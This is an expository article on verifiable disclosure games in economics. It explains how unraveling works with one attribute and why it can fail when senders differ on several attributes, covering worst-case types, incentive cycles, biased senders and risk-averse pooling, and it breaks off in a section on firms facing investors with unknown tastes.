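# Partial unraveling in disclosure when senders differ on several attributes

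## Why silence normally reveals bad news

Disclosure games, sometimes called persuasion games, model situations in which one party, the sender, knows something that matters for another party's decision and chooses how much of it to reveal. The other party, the receiver, acts on what it learns. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the examples of a seller who shows audited accounts to possible buyers of an asset, a driver who shows a past record to an insurer, and a worker who tells a prospective employer her current salary. The sender's type is everything it privately knows about itself. A type may be a single number, such as the weight of a diamond, or a list of attributes, such as the speed and fuel use of a car.

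The sender in these games can withhold information but cannot lie, a setting economists call verifiable disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a diamond that weighs one ounce. The seller may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two ounces. Grossman justifies the ban on lies by assuming that anyone can check a statement for free after the sale, so an honest seller would back it with a warranty and buyers would disregard a seller who refused to. Formally, a message is a set of types that includes the sender's true type. Full disclosure is a set with one member, silence is the set of all possible types, and a vague statement is anything in between.

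To predict what the two parties will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies and beliefs that neither side has reason to abandon. The sender's strategy specifies a message for each type, the receiver's strategy specifies a response to each message, and the receiver's beliefs specify how likely each type is after each message. Ali and colleagues set four conditions. First, each type of sender picks the message that is best for it. Second, the receiver picks the best response given its beliefs. Third, the receiver gives no probability to a type that could not have sent the message. Fourth, the receiver's beliefs match the sender's strategy. For example, if only low-quality sellers stay silent, the receiver believes that a silent seller is low-quality.

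The receiver needs a sensible response even to messages that no type sends in equilibrium. Milgrom (1981) shows in *Good News and Bad News* that otherwise a buyer could ignore whatever a salesman reports, the salesman could report nothing useful, and neither would gain by changing course alone. Milgrom rejects this outcome as unnatural because a buyer with precise and relevant data would use it. He therefore requires the buyer to form a belief after every possible report and to act on that belief.

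### Unraveling with one attribute

Suppose a product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The sender knows the quality and wants the highest price it can get. The receiver does not know the quality and pays a price equal to the quality it expects. The sender can prove the quality at no cost or stay silent.

If all five types stay silent, their average quality is 3, so the receiver pays 3 for a silent sender's product. Types 4 and 5 can do better by proving their quality, so they disclose. Silence can then come only from types 1, 2 and 3, whose average quality is 2, so type 3 does better by disclosing. Type 2 then discloses for the same reason.

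| Types still silent | Price for silence | Types that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Only type 1 remains, and it gets a price of 1 whether it discloses or not. The receiver therefore learns the quality in every case. Economists call this chain of reasoning unraveling. The rows of the table are steps in the argument, and both parties can work through all of them before the sender makes its single choice.

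The particular numbers do not matter much. In any group of types with different qualities, the average is below the quality of the best member, so the best member gains by disclosing. Applied to this example, Milgrom's proof reaches the result in a single step. Each type can get a price equal to its own quality by disclosing, so in equilibrium no type gets less than that. The receiver pays the quality it expects, and in equilibrium its expectations are right on average, so the average price over the five types must equal the average quality, which is 3. Since no type gets less than its own quality and the two averages are equal, no type can get more than its own quality either. Every type therefore gets the same price as it would under full disclosure.

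Sellers gain no more from vague statements than from silence. In Grossman's example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes, and buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. A label that promises at least six apples means that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. A box without a label is empty. This reasoning is called skeptical inference, in which buyers assume that any vague or missing information comes from the least favourable type that could have sent it. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism".

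Buyers can be skeptical of silence without any experience with the seller. Grossman considers a monopolist who sells once and has no reputation to protect, since such a seller has the most to gain from concealment. Buyers can still work out from the seller's incentives that only the worst seller would profit by saying nothing.

The example with qualities 1 to 5 supports two claims that Ali and colleagues distinguish. The weaker claim is that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists, meaning a stable outcome in which every type reveals itself and none gains by falling silent. This holds if the receiver responds to silence with a belief bad enough to make silence unprofitable. The stronger claim is that every equilibrium has full disclosure. This requires every possible group of silent types to contain at least one member who strictly prefers to disclose. Because the two claims rest on different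 reasoning, a change to the game can remove the support for one but not the other.

### Where the argument comes from and what it assumes

Hart and Grossman (1980) derived the result for offers to buy companies in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, and Grossman (1981) presented his article as a generalization to product quality. He wrote against the background of the "lemons problem", in which sellers of good items cannot distinguish themselves from sellers of bad ones, so everything sells at the same price. Some had argued that sellers mislead buyers by withholding useful facts they could disclose cheaply, and that the law should therefore compel disclosure. Grossman replied that a law against lying is enough when disclosure is free. He added that readers should treat this policy conclusion "with extreme caution", since the theorem fails once disclosure has a cost. Milgrom (1981) reached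 the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them.

Both authors assume that disclosure costs nothing and that the receiver knows the sender has the facts. If either condition fails, some senders may stay silent for reasons unrelated to how many attributes they have. However, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that a cost does not always prevent full disclosure.

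The argument also requires that senders can prove enough about their quality. Suppose the only certificate proves that quality is 3 or more. Types 3, 4 and 5 would all present it and receive 4, their average, while types 1 and 2 would stay silent and receive 1.5. Types 4 and 5 would like to separate themselves from type 3 but cannot. Senders don't need to prove their exact quality, however. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, point out that when types are ordered and each wants to pass for a higher one, it is enough that each can prove a lower limit equal to its true value, as the apple seller does. Milgrom adds a limit on the receiver's side. If the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports as many of the most favourable pieces as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that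 the rest are no better than the weakest piece reported.

The most important assumption for what follows is that sender and receiver both know a single ranking of types from worst to best, and that every type wants the receiver to rank it higher. The second part can fail even with one attribute. Ali and colleagues describe a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good. If she does, the monopolist charges her exactly that amount and she gains nothing, so no type is eager to disclose her value.

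The first half, the common order, is less restrictive than it may seem. Grossman describes each product by a list of values for its many characteristics, then converts the list into a single number, the price a buyer would pay for a product known to have those characteristics. Because he assumes that all buyers are identical, this number ranks every possible product from worst to best, and the argument works as it does for apples. Milgrom's salesman also has many pieces of data, but they matter to the buyer only for what they imply about one quality number. Hagenbach and colleagues note that most of the later literature has relied on a similar condition.

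Grossman saw a difficulty when buyers differ. A seller who leaves buyers in some doubt exposes them to risk, and if those who would pay more also tolerate risk differently, the seller might use that risk to sort them and earn more. He thought sellers probably had better ways to do this, such as random price cuts, and did not pursue the point.

### Two attributes and no ranking

Two attributes are enough to make the difficulty concrete. Let the sender be a job applicant and the receiver an employer, and let each applicant have a score between 0 and 1 for technical skill and another for skill with clients. There are four possible types:

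- A = (1, 0), excellent technically and hopeless with clients;
- B = (0, 1), the reverse;
- C = (0.6, 0.6), fairly good at both;
- Z = (0, 0), no good at either.

A and B are lopsided types and C is a balanced type. One type dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A dominates Z because it is better on technical skill and equal with clients. B dominates Z because it is better with clients and equal on technical skill. C dominates Z because it is better on both. Two types are unranked if neither dominates the other, as with any two of A, B and C. A is better than B on technical skill but worse with clients. C is 0.4 below A on technical skill and 0.6 above A with clients, and it is 0.4 below B with clients and 0.6 above B on technical skill.

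Disclosure can still unravel among unranked types if the sender knows what the receiver cares about. Suppose it is common knowledge that the employer puts a weight of 0.8 on technical skill and 0.2 on skill with clients, and pays each applicant the weighted sum, which economists call an index. A is then worth 0.8, C is worth 0.6, B is worth 0.2 and Z is worth 0. If the four types are equally likely and all stay silent, the employer pays each the average, 0.4, so A and C disclose. The pay for silence then falls to 0.1, the average of B and Z, so B discloses too. The known weights play the same role here as identical buyers do in Grossman's model.

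An employer with the opposite weights would value B at 0.8, C at 0.6 and A at 0.2. An applicant who does not know which employer will read the application therefore cannot tell whether A or B will be valued more. The other three types still dominate Z, but none of them dominates another.

Unraveling might seem to stop when no type is worst, because a skeptical receiver then has no worst type to assume when a sender is silent. If Z is ruled out, say because every applicant has passed a basic screening, a silent applicant might be A, who is weak with clients, B, who is weak technically, or C, and none of these is worse than the others. On this argument, the receiver cannot punish silence, so several types can stay silent together, which economists call pooling. The receiver can then only respond to their average.

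Two steps in this argument need testing. The first is that if no type dominates another, there is no worst type. Hagenbach and colleagues identify the worst type in a group by checking whether any other member would gain if the receiver mistook it for that type, and a group may have a worst type in this sense even when its members are unranked on their attributes. The second is that if there is no worst type, the types stay silent. Types stay silent together only if each does at least as well that way as by disclosing, and it remains to be seen what would make this true for A, B and C at once.

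## What makes a type the worst one

Types A, B and C can't be ranked by their scores, but Hagenbach and colleagues look for the worst type by asking what each type would gain if the receiver mistook it for another.

Let v(s | t) be type t's payoff when the receiver believes it is type s and responds accordingly. If every type discloses, type t gets v(t | t). Type t wants to masquerade as type s if v(s | t) is greater than v(t | t). We can draw these incentives as a diagram with a dot for each type and an arrow from t to s whenever t wants to masquerade as s. A worst-case type in a group is one that no other member wants to masquerade as, so no arrow from another member points to it. A group can have one worst-case type, several or none.

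The employer who is known to care mostly about technical skill values A at 0.8, C at 0.6 and B at 0.2. B would earn more by passing for C or A, and C would earn more by passing for A, so the arrows run from B to C, from B to A and from C to A. No arrow points to B, so B is the worst-case type, even though B is better with clients than A or C. The employer can assume that a silent applicant is B and pay 0.2, and then nobody gains by staying silent.

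The worst-case type is not always the one the receiver likes least. When a monopolist charges each buyer exactly the value she proves, every buyer would like to pass for someone who values the good less. A buyer who values it at 5 and passes for one who values it at 3 saves 2. The worst-case type is the buyer who values the good most, because no other buyer wants to pass for her, yet she is the buyer the monopolist likes most.

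### When full disclosure is possible

An applicant who proves only that her technical score is at least 0.5 could be A or C, while a silent applicant could be any of the three. A full-disclosure equilibrium needs a response to every such message that leaves no type better off for having sent it. The simplest way to find one is for the receiver to assume that an unexpected message came from one particular type. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that a full-disclosure equilibrium supported by beliefs of this kind exists exactly when two conditions hold:

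- for every possible message, the group of types that could send it has a worst-case type;
- every type has a message of its own, different from the other types' messages, for which it is itself a worst-case type among those who could send it.

They call a set of messages that meets the second condition an evidence base.

The conditions are enough because no type gains by deviating. Each type sends its message from the evidence base, and the receiver attributes any other message to a worst-case type. If a type sends an unexpected message, the receiver mistakes the sender for a type it does not want to masquerade as. A type that copies another type's message also gains nothing, because that other type is a worst-case type among all the types that could send the message.

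The conditions are also necessary. If a message has no worst-case type, then whichever type the receiver attributes it to, another type that can send it will do so to pass as that type. If there is no evidence base, then however the types divide the messages among themselves, some type gains by sending another's message.

When each type can prove exactly what it is, as the job applicants can, there is always an evidence base. But exact proof is not necessary. Hagenbach and colleagues give an example with three types, in which type 1 wants to masquerade as type 2 but not as type 3, and type 2 wants to masquerade as type 3. Suppose no type can prove exactly what it is, but each can prove that it is one of two types. Type 3 can then send the message "1 or 3", which only type 1 could copy, and type 1 does not want to. Type 2 sends "2 or 3" and type 1 sends "1 or 2". The receiver learns the type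 in every case, although each message names two types. If type 3 could only stay silent or send "2 or 3", type 2 could copy it either way, and full disclosure would be impossible whatever the receiver believed.

The theorem requires the receiver to attribute an unexpected message to a single type. Hagenbach and colleagues adopt this restriction to keep the problem tractable. They note that some games may have full-disclosure equilibria that only a belief spread over several types can support.

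### A ranking based on incentives

If a sender can make any true statement, however vague, then for any group of types there is a message that exactly those types can send. Full disclosure with single-type beliefs then requires every group to have a worst-case type. We can test for this by looking for cycles, which are chains of arrows that lead back to where they started, instead of checking each group.

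If there is a cycle, its members form a group with no worst-case type, because an arrow points to each of them. Conversely, if a finite group has no worst-case type, we can start from any member and keep stepping back along arrows forever, because an arrow points to every member. Since the group is finite, this path must eventually return to a type it has already visited, which makes a cycle. Every group therefore has a worst-case type exactly when there are no cycles.

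Hagenbach and colleagues show that the absence of cycles is in turn equivalent to being able to rank the types, giving each a number w such that every arrow points from a lower number to a higher one. With a finite number of types, the numbers are easy to construct. We give 1 to every type that no arrow points to and remove those types. We then give 2 to every type that no remaining arrow points to, remove those, and continue until none is left. If t wants to masquerade as s, then s is removed only after t, so s gets a higher number. For the employer who cares mostly about technical skill, the numbers are 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for A.

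The ranking only has to agree with the arrows that exist, so a type need not want to masquerade as every type with a higher number. In the three-type example, type 3 has the highest number, but type 1 does not want to masquerade as it.

### Why several attributes need not matter

Suppose a sender's payoff from being taken for type s does not depend on the sender's true type, so that v(s | t) = w(s) for every true type t. This holds for a seller who wants the highest price, because a buyer who believes that a car is fast and economical pays the same price whatever the car is really like. Type t then wants to masquerade as s exactly when w(s) is greater than w(t).

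All arrows therefore point towards higher values of w, so there can be no cycle. A cycle through A, B and C, for example, would require w(A) < w(B) < w(C) < w(A), which is impossible. In any group, the worst-case type is the one with the lowest w. The proof is the same however many attributes the types have, even if no two of them are ranked. Hagenbach and colleagues give Milgrom's seller as one case.

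Even if the sender does not know the receiver's weights, the receiver can still have a worst-case type to assume when a sender is silent. This holds if all types have the same beliefs about which receivers they are likely to meet and each cares about its average payoff. In that case, w(s) is the average gain from being taken for s.

The result shows that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists, but there may be others. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example with two attributes and payoffs that do not depend on the sender's type. In one equilibrium all types disclose, and in another all types stay silent.

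Payoffs can also depend on the sender's true type without creating cycles. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended Milgrom's result from senders who always want a higher response to senders whose ideal response varies with their type. Hagenbach and colleagues add a condition that rules out cycles among types on a line. Whenever one type would rather be taken for a higher type than a lower one, every type above it must prefer this too. Two types then cannot each want to be taken for the other, because if the lower one wants to be taken for the higher one, the higher one would rather be taken for itself than for the lower one. Longer cycles are impossible for a similar reason.

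One application is a committee whose members share evidence before voting on a proposal. A member who convinces the others that her evidence is favourable wins votes for the proposal, and those votes are worth more to her if the evidence really is favourable. If the members' evidence is independent and each can prove what she knows, there is a full-disclosure equilibrium under any voting rule.

Another of their examples allows any number of attributes. A sender wants the receiver to judge her accurately, but also wants to seem close to one of several social stereotypes. If she passes for type s, her loss is the distance between s and her true type t, plus λ(t) times the distance between s and the nearest stereotype. The factor λ(t) measures how much she cares about conforming and can vary by type. Passing for another type always makes the receiver's judgement less accurate, so she does it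 only if that type is closer to a stereotype than she is. Every arrow therefore points towards a type that is closer to a stereotype, and the receiver can assume that a vague sender is as far from the nearest stereotype as her message allows.

The same reasoning works whenever v(s | t) is the sum of a term that is highest when the sender passes for herself, a positive multiple of some function g(s), and a term that depends only on t. The function g then ranks the types. The multiple can depend on the sender's type, so types can differ in how much a higher g(s) adds to v, but it adds a positive amount for every type, which rules out cycles.

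### Three specialists in a cycle

Cycles appear when types disagree about the direction itself. Consider a firm that has three kinds of applicant, an engineer, a designer and a manager, whose skills are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). No two of them are ranked. The firm can give an applicant one of three roles or no role. Each applicant would like the role that suits her, but would like one of the other roles more:

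| Applicant | Engineer's role | Designer's role | Manager's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Designer | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Manager | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The firm gets 1 if it gives the applicant a role that matches her specialty, 0 if the role does not match, and r, a number between 0 and 1, if it gives her no role. Each applicant can prove her specialty, rule out one of the other two, or say nothing.

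If everyone discloses, the firm matches each applicant to her own role and each gets 1. The engineer would get 2 if the firm took her for the designer, the designer would get 2 if it took her for the manager, and the manager would get 2 if it took her for the engineer. These gains form a cycle, so there is no worst-case type for the firm to assume when an applicant is silent. Whichever type it assumes, one of the others gains by staying silent.

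The problem arises only when the applicant is silent. If she rules out one specialty, one of the remaining two is always a worst-case type. For example, if she proves that she is not the manager, the firm can assume that she is the engineer, because the designer would get only 0.5 in the engineer's role. Hagenbach and colleagues make the same point with a four-type example in which adding one vague message destroys a full-disclosure equilibrium with single-type beliefs. Without cycles, adding messages cannot do this, because every group of types already has a worst-case type.

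Whether full disclosure fails among the specialists depends on what the firm does when it is unsure. Suppose first that r is below 1/3. Whatever the firm believes about a silent applicant, at least one of the three specialties has a probability of 1/3 or more. Giving the matching role is worth at least 1/3, which is more than r, so the firm always gives a role. If it is indifferent between roles, it may choose among them at random.

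Each column of the table adds up to 3.5, so the payoffs that the three types would get from silence add up to 3.5 whichever role the firm gives silent applicants, even if it randomizes among roles. Their payoffs from disclosure add up to 3. At least one type must therefore get more from silence than from disclosure, so full disclosure fails for every belief the firm could hold, including mixed ones.

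The outcome depends partly on how common each type of specialist is. If they are equally common, they can all stay silent. The firm is then indifferent between the three roles and can choose one at random, which gives each applicant an average of 3.5/3, or about 1.17. Nobody gains by disclosing. The firm gets only 1/3, compared with 1 under full disclosure.

If engineers are at least as common as managers, there is also an equilibrium in which the designer discloses while the engineer and the manager pool by staying silent. The firm gives silent applicants the engineer's role, so the engineer gets 1, as she would by disclosing, and the manager gets 2. The designer would get only 0.5 from silence, so she prefers to prove her specialty.

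Now suppose that r is above 1/3, and that having no role is worth less than 1 to every applicant. If an applicant is silent, the firm can believe that the three specialties are equally likely. Giving any role is then worth 1/3 to the firm, so it gives none. A silent applicant gets less than 1, so all three prefer to disclose. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium, even though there is still no worst-case type.

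The theorem about single-type beliefs does not cover this equilibrium, because the firm's belief is spread over all three types. Hagenbach and colleagues also use a mixed belief, in an example where the cycle arises because the receiver does not know which of two policies the sender favours. In both cases, the receiver is unsure of the sender's type and so chooses a response that is bad for every type. If having no role were worth more than 1 to the applicants, the firm's uncertainty would not deter anyone from staying silent. Every response to silence, including a random choice between roles and no role, would then give the three types more than 3 in total, and full disclosure would fail for any r.

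A cycle of incentives removes the worst-case type, but full disclosure can still occur if the receiver has a response that it would choose under some belief and that no type prefers to disclosure.

### Biased senders with several attributes

The specialists' payoffs are constructed to make a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues also study a more common model of conflict, in which the sender is biased, and derive a condition under which the bias creates no cycles.

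In this model, a type t is a point with one coordinate for each attribute. The bias b(t) is the distance and direction from t to the point that the sender would most like the receiver to believe in, which is t + b(t). The sender's payoff falls with the squared distance between this target and the type it passes for:

v(s | t) = −|s − t − b(t)|²

The paper also allows some attributes to count more than others in the distance. When they all count equally, as they do here, the paper's condition has two parts. First, the bias must be the gradient of some function φ, so that every type's bias points in the direction in which φ increases fastest. Second, the matrix of derivatives of the target t + b(t) must be positive semi-definite. With one attribute, the second part means that a higher type never has a lower target than a lower type.

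Under these conditions the height φ is itself the number that ranks the types. To see this, expand the squares in v. Type t wants to masquerade as s exactly when

b(t) · (s − t) > ½|s − t|²

Let ψ(t) = φ(t) + ½|t|². The condition on targets makes ψ convex, and a convex function never lies below any of its tangents. This gives

ψ(s) − ψ(t) ≥ b(t) · (s − t) + t · (s − t)

If t wants to masquerade as s, the right-hand side is greater than ½|s − t|² + t · (s − t), which simplifies to ½|s|² − ½|t|². Subtracting this from both sides leaves φ(s) − φ(t) > 0. Every arrow therefore points to a type with a higher φ, so there are no cycles, and the worst-case type in any group is the one with the lowest φ.

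For example, suppose the only attribute is a position on a political scale with 0 at the centre. If every type wants to seem more extreme than it is, φ is lowest at the centre. The receiver can then assume that a vague sender is as moderate as the message allows, so extremists will prove that they are extreme.

If every type wants to seem more moderate, the result depends on how strongly types are pulled towards the centre. Let b(t) = −kt, so that the pull is k times the type's distance from the centre, and consider types at 1 and −1.

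- With k = 0.5, type 1 has a target of 0.5. Its true position is 0.5 away from this target and −1 is 1.5 away, so it does not want to masquerade as −1.
- With k = 1.5, type 1 has a target of −0.5. Its true position is now 1.5 away and −1 is only 0.5 away, so it does want to masquerade as −1. By symmetry, type −1 wants to masquerade as type 1.

The two types form a cycle once k exceeds 1. The pull towards the centre is then greater than the type's own distance from it, so the sender wants to seem to be on the other side of the centre.

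A sender with two attributes may want to exaggerate the first and play down the second. Hagenbach and colleagues consider such a sender, with bias (α₁t₁, −α₂t₂), where α₁ and α₂ are positive. There are no cycles if α₂ is at most 1, whatever the value of α₁.

With two attributes, the bias can also pull the sender around the centre, which is impossible with one. Take four types at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let the bias at a point (x, y) be (−2y, 2x). Type (1, 0) then has the target (1, 2). The squared distance from this target is 4 to (1, 0) and 2 to (0, 1), so the type wants to masquerade as (0, 1). Similarly, (0, 1) wants to masquerade as (−1, 0), (−1, 0) as (0, −1), and (0, −1) as (1, 0).

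No landscape φ can produce this bias, because a path that always goes uphill cannot return to its starting point. Even if the pull is only half as long as the distance from the centre, eight types spaced evenly around the circle are enough to form a cycle.

### Beliefs that fall between types

Once a cycle exists, the receiver can deter silence only with a mixed belief. *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis 2008) analyses this possibility for types that lie on a line. The receiver chooses an action on a scale, such as how much to spend, and its ideal action rises with the sender's type. When the receiver is unsure of the type, its best action is one that would suit some type between those it considers possible.

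Mathis calls this in-between type a worst-case inference if no type that could have sent the message prefers the resulting action to the one it would get by disclosing. He proves that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists exactly when every message has a worst-case inference and the sender has what Hagenbach and colleagues call an evidence base. His first condition is weaker than theirs because the inferred type does not have to be one that could have sent the message.

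This extra freedom does not help a receiver who faces two types that want to masquerade as each other. Consider again the types at 1 and −1 with k = 1.5, and suppose the receiver's action equals the position it expects. If it responds to silence with 0, type 1 gains, because 0 is closer to its target of −0.5 than its true position is. Type −1 gains for the same reason. Choosing an action nearer to one end does not solve the problem, because each type's payoff rises up to its target and falls after it, so a type that prefers the far end to its own position also prefers everything in between. At least one of the two types therefore gains from silence, whatever action the receiver takes between −1 and 1.

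Mathis reports a result by Giovannoni and Seidmann showing that this holds generally on a line. If payoffs have a single peak of this kind and the sender can make any true statement, full disclosure fails exactly when two types each want to masquerade as the other.

Hagenbach and colleagues prove that any longer cycle on a line can be shortened to a pair, so longer cycles make no difference there. In a cycle of three or more types, at least one arrow must jump over another member of the cycle, since otherwise the chain would run in one direction and never return. The type at the start of that arrow prefers the far type to itself, so it also prefers the type it jumped over. The cycle can therefore leave out the far type. Repeating this step leaves two types that want to masquerade as each other.

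The three specialists form a cycle in which no two want to pass for each other. For example, the engineer wants to pass for the designer, but the designer doesn't want to pass for the engineer. They therefore can't be placed on a line so that everyone's payoff has a single peak. If the order is engineer, designer, manager, then the manager's payoff is highest at the far end and lowest in the middle. The other orders fail in the same way for one of the other applicants.

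The four types around the circle have no such pair either, but here a mixed belief does support full disclosure. Suppose the receiver again chooses the position it expects and, after silence, believes that all four types are equally likely, so it chooses (0, 0). The squared distance from type (1, 0)'s target to the receiver's choice is then 5, compared with 4 if the type discloses, so it prefers to disclose. By symmetry, so do the other three. If a message rules out at least one type, the cycle is broken and the receiver can assume a worst-case type among those that remain. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium even though no type is the worst one to assume after silence.

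## When the sender does not know how the receiver weighs the attributes

An applicant often knows her own skills better than she knows what an employer is looking for. Suppose employers differ in the weights they put on technical skill and on skill with clients. An applicant must decide what to disclose before she learns which kind of employer she faces, though she knows how common each kind is. The employer knows its own weights and pays the applicant's expected quality under those weights. The weights are independent of the applicant's skills, so a technically strong applicant is no more likely than a weak one to meet an employer that puts a high weight on technical skill.

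### Average weights restore the ranking

Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the employer's weights, and let m₁ and m₂ be the average scores of the applicants who send a particular message. An employer that receives the message pays ω₁m₁ + ω₂m₂. The applicant does not know the weights, so the payment she expects is

ω̄₁m₁ + ω̄₂m₂

where ω̄₁ and ω̄₂ are the average weights across employers. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average payment, she acts as she would towards a single employer that had the average weights. Every type then has an index, w(t) = ω̄₁t₁ + ω̄₂t₂, and a message is worth the average index of the types that send it.

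Milgrom's accounting argument now works as it did for one attribute, with the index in place of quality, so each type gets its own index. Two types can therefore send the same message only if their indices are equal. If senders can only prove their type or stay silent, the silent types must also have the lowest index, because any type with a lower index would gain by joining them. If senders can make vague statements, types with equal indices at any level can share one, such as "I am either A or B". They lose nothing by doing so, but the employer does not learn which of the two it is hiring.

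In the most extreme case, half of all employers care only about technical skill and half care only about skill with clients, so the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Disclosure is then worth 0.5 to A = (1, 0) and to B = (0, 1), 0.6 to C = (0.6, 0.6), and 0 to Z = (0, 0).

Suppose Z is ruled out and the other three types are equally likely. If all three stay silent, silence is worth 0.533, so C does better by disclosing. A and B then get 0.5 whether they disclose or not, so both may stay silent. If instead A, B and Z are equally common and all stay silent, each attribute averages 1/3, so A and B do better by disclosing.

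The index works only if all types expect the same weights. Suppose each lopsided applicant is pessimistic. A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the employer wants skill with clients, and B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it wants technical skill. At least one of them is wrong, but each acts on her own estimate. Each expects 0.3 from disclosure and would expect 0.7 if she could pass for the other, so they form a cycle of two. If both stay silent and the employer considers them equally likely, each expects 0.5. Their payoffs from silence add up to 1 whatever the employer believes about a silent applicant, while their payoffs from disclosure add up to 0.6. At least one of them therefore does better by staying silent, which makes full disclosure impossible.

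### Silence as insurance

Risk aversion can also sustain a pool when expectations are shared. A risk-averse sender prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average. Suppose the applicant values a payment p at √p. The first 0.5 then adds 0.707 to her payoff, and the next 0.5 adds only 0.293.

| Applicant | Payment after disclosure | Value if risk-neutral | Value at √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
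| B | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A and B are equally common and both stay silent, either kind of employer pays them 0.5. This is worth √0.5, or 0.707, to each of them, compared with 0.5 from disclosure. They insure each other by giving up the chance of a payment of 1 to avoid the risk of getting 0. C discloses because either employer then pays her 0.6, which is worth 0.775 to her.

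The pool can survive even if it includes Z. Let z be Z's share of the silent pool, with A and B equally common in the rest. Each attribute then averages (1 − z)/2, and A and B stay silent as long as

√((1 − z)/2) ≥ 0.5

which holds when z is at most 1/2. If all four types are equally common, Z makes up a third of the pool and silence is worth 0.577. A, B and Z stay silent and C discloses. Every other type dominates Z, and the employer knows that a third of silent applicants have neither skill, but A and B still prefer silence.

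The pool survives only if the applicant is both uncertain about the weights and risk-averse. If she knows the weights, she knows what each employer would pay her, and taking the square root of every payment doesn't change their order. The pool then unravels from the top, as it did with a known employer. If she is uncertain but risk-neutral, only the index matters to her, and the pool unravels again.

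The pool also becomes harder to sustain as uncertainty about the weights shrinks. Suppose every employer cares about both skills, and its weight on technical skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest on skill with clients. The average weights are still 0.5 and 0.5, but disclosure is less risky. It is worth 2/3 to A and B, so they stay silent only if Z is at most a ninth of the pool.

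Uneven odds have a similar effect. If, as before, each employer cares about only one skill and a share q want technical skill, disclosure is worth q to A and 1 − q to B. With equal numbers of A and B and no Z, silence is worth 0.707 to each, so the pool holds only if q lies between 0.293 and 0.707. A discloses if q is higher, and B if it is lower.

A balanced type may still stay silent. An applicant with scores (0.3, 0.3) faces no risk from disclosure, but disclosing is worth only 0.548 to her, so she would rather stay silent along with A and B. C discloses because her scores are both balanced and fairly high.

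More risk-averse senders can stay silent even when Z makes up a larger share of the pool. The second column of the next table gives the sure payment that A would accept in place of a coin flip between 1 and 0, and the third gives the largest share of Z at which A and B still stay silent.

| Value of a payment p | Sure payment as good as the coin flip | Largest share of Z |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.50 | 0% |
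| p to the power 0.75 | 0.40 | 21% |
| square root of p | 0.25 | 50% |
| cube root of p | 0.125 | 75% |

### Whether full disclosure is still possible

Risk aversion makes pooling possible without making full disclosure impossible. All applicants have the same view of employers and the same attitude to risk, so the value of being taken for type s is the same for everyone:

w(s) = ½√s₁ + ½√s₂

Payoffs here do not depend on the sender's true type, so there can be no cycle, and the type with the lowest w is the worst-case type. If Z is possible, the employer can assume a silent applicant is Z. If Z is ruled out, it can assume she is A, since being taken for A is worth 0.5 to everyone and nobody gets less than that by disclosing.

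Without Z, however, this equilibrium requires the employer to be certain which specialist is silent. If it gives probability β to A and the rest to B, silence is worth ½(√β + √(1 − β)), which is more than 0.5 for any β strictly between 0 and 1, so both specialists prefer silence. If Z is possible, the employer can deter A, B and C without that certainty. If it gives Z a probability of at least 1/2 and divides the rest equally between A and B, silence is worth at most 0.5, so none of the three gains by it. Only Z would then gain from silence, and an employer that works this out recognizes a silent applicant as Z.

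The skeptical reading also looks arbitrary when A and B have the same reason to be silent. Gieczewski and Titova propose a test for this. An equilibrium fails if some group of types could announce a joint change in what they say, and every member would gain once the receiver correctly worked out which types would want to join. Full disclosure among A, B and C fails this test because A and B can each announce that they are one of the two specialists. If the employer believes exactly that, each gets 0.707 instead of 0.5.

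If Z is possible, the result of the test depends on which messages senders can send. If they can only prove their type or stay silent, Z can copy a silent specialist, and the equilibrium in which A, B and Z all stay silent passes. If they can make any true statement, A and B can each prove that they are one of the two specialists, which Z cannot do. Pooling with Z then fails the test, and so does full disclosure. In the outcome that passes, C proves her type, A and B prove that they have one skill without revealing which, and the employer recognizes Z.

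Ali and colleagues show how wide the range of equilibria can be before any such test is applied. In their terms, a sender favours uncertainty if she never does strictly better by revealing her type than by leaving the receiver with any other belief. A and B meet this condition when they are the only types, because every belief about them is worth at least 0.5. Suppose that a sender favours uncertainty, every message has a worst-case type and types vary continuously. Ali and colleagues prove that disclosure can then come arbitrarily close to any payoffs that the sender and receiver could get if the sender committed in advance to a rule for releasing information. C does not favour uncertainty, because she does better by proving her type than by letting the employer take her for A.

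### Firms that face investors with unknown tastes

*Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) applies this reasoning to firms that do not know what their audience wants. In a short account for non-specialists on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng describe a firm that sells securities and privately knows how variable its cash flow is. Some investors would pay more for variable cash flow and others less, and the firm does not know which kind it faces. Bond and Zeng also mention a politician deciding whether to release old tax returns. Some voters would see a high income as a sign of success, while others would hold it against him that he had paid little tax on it.

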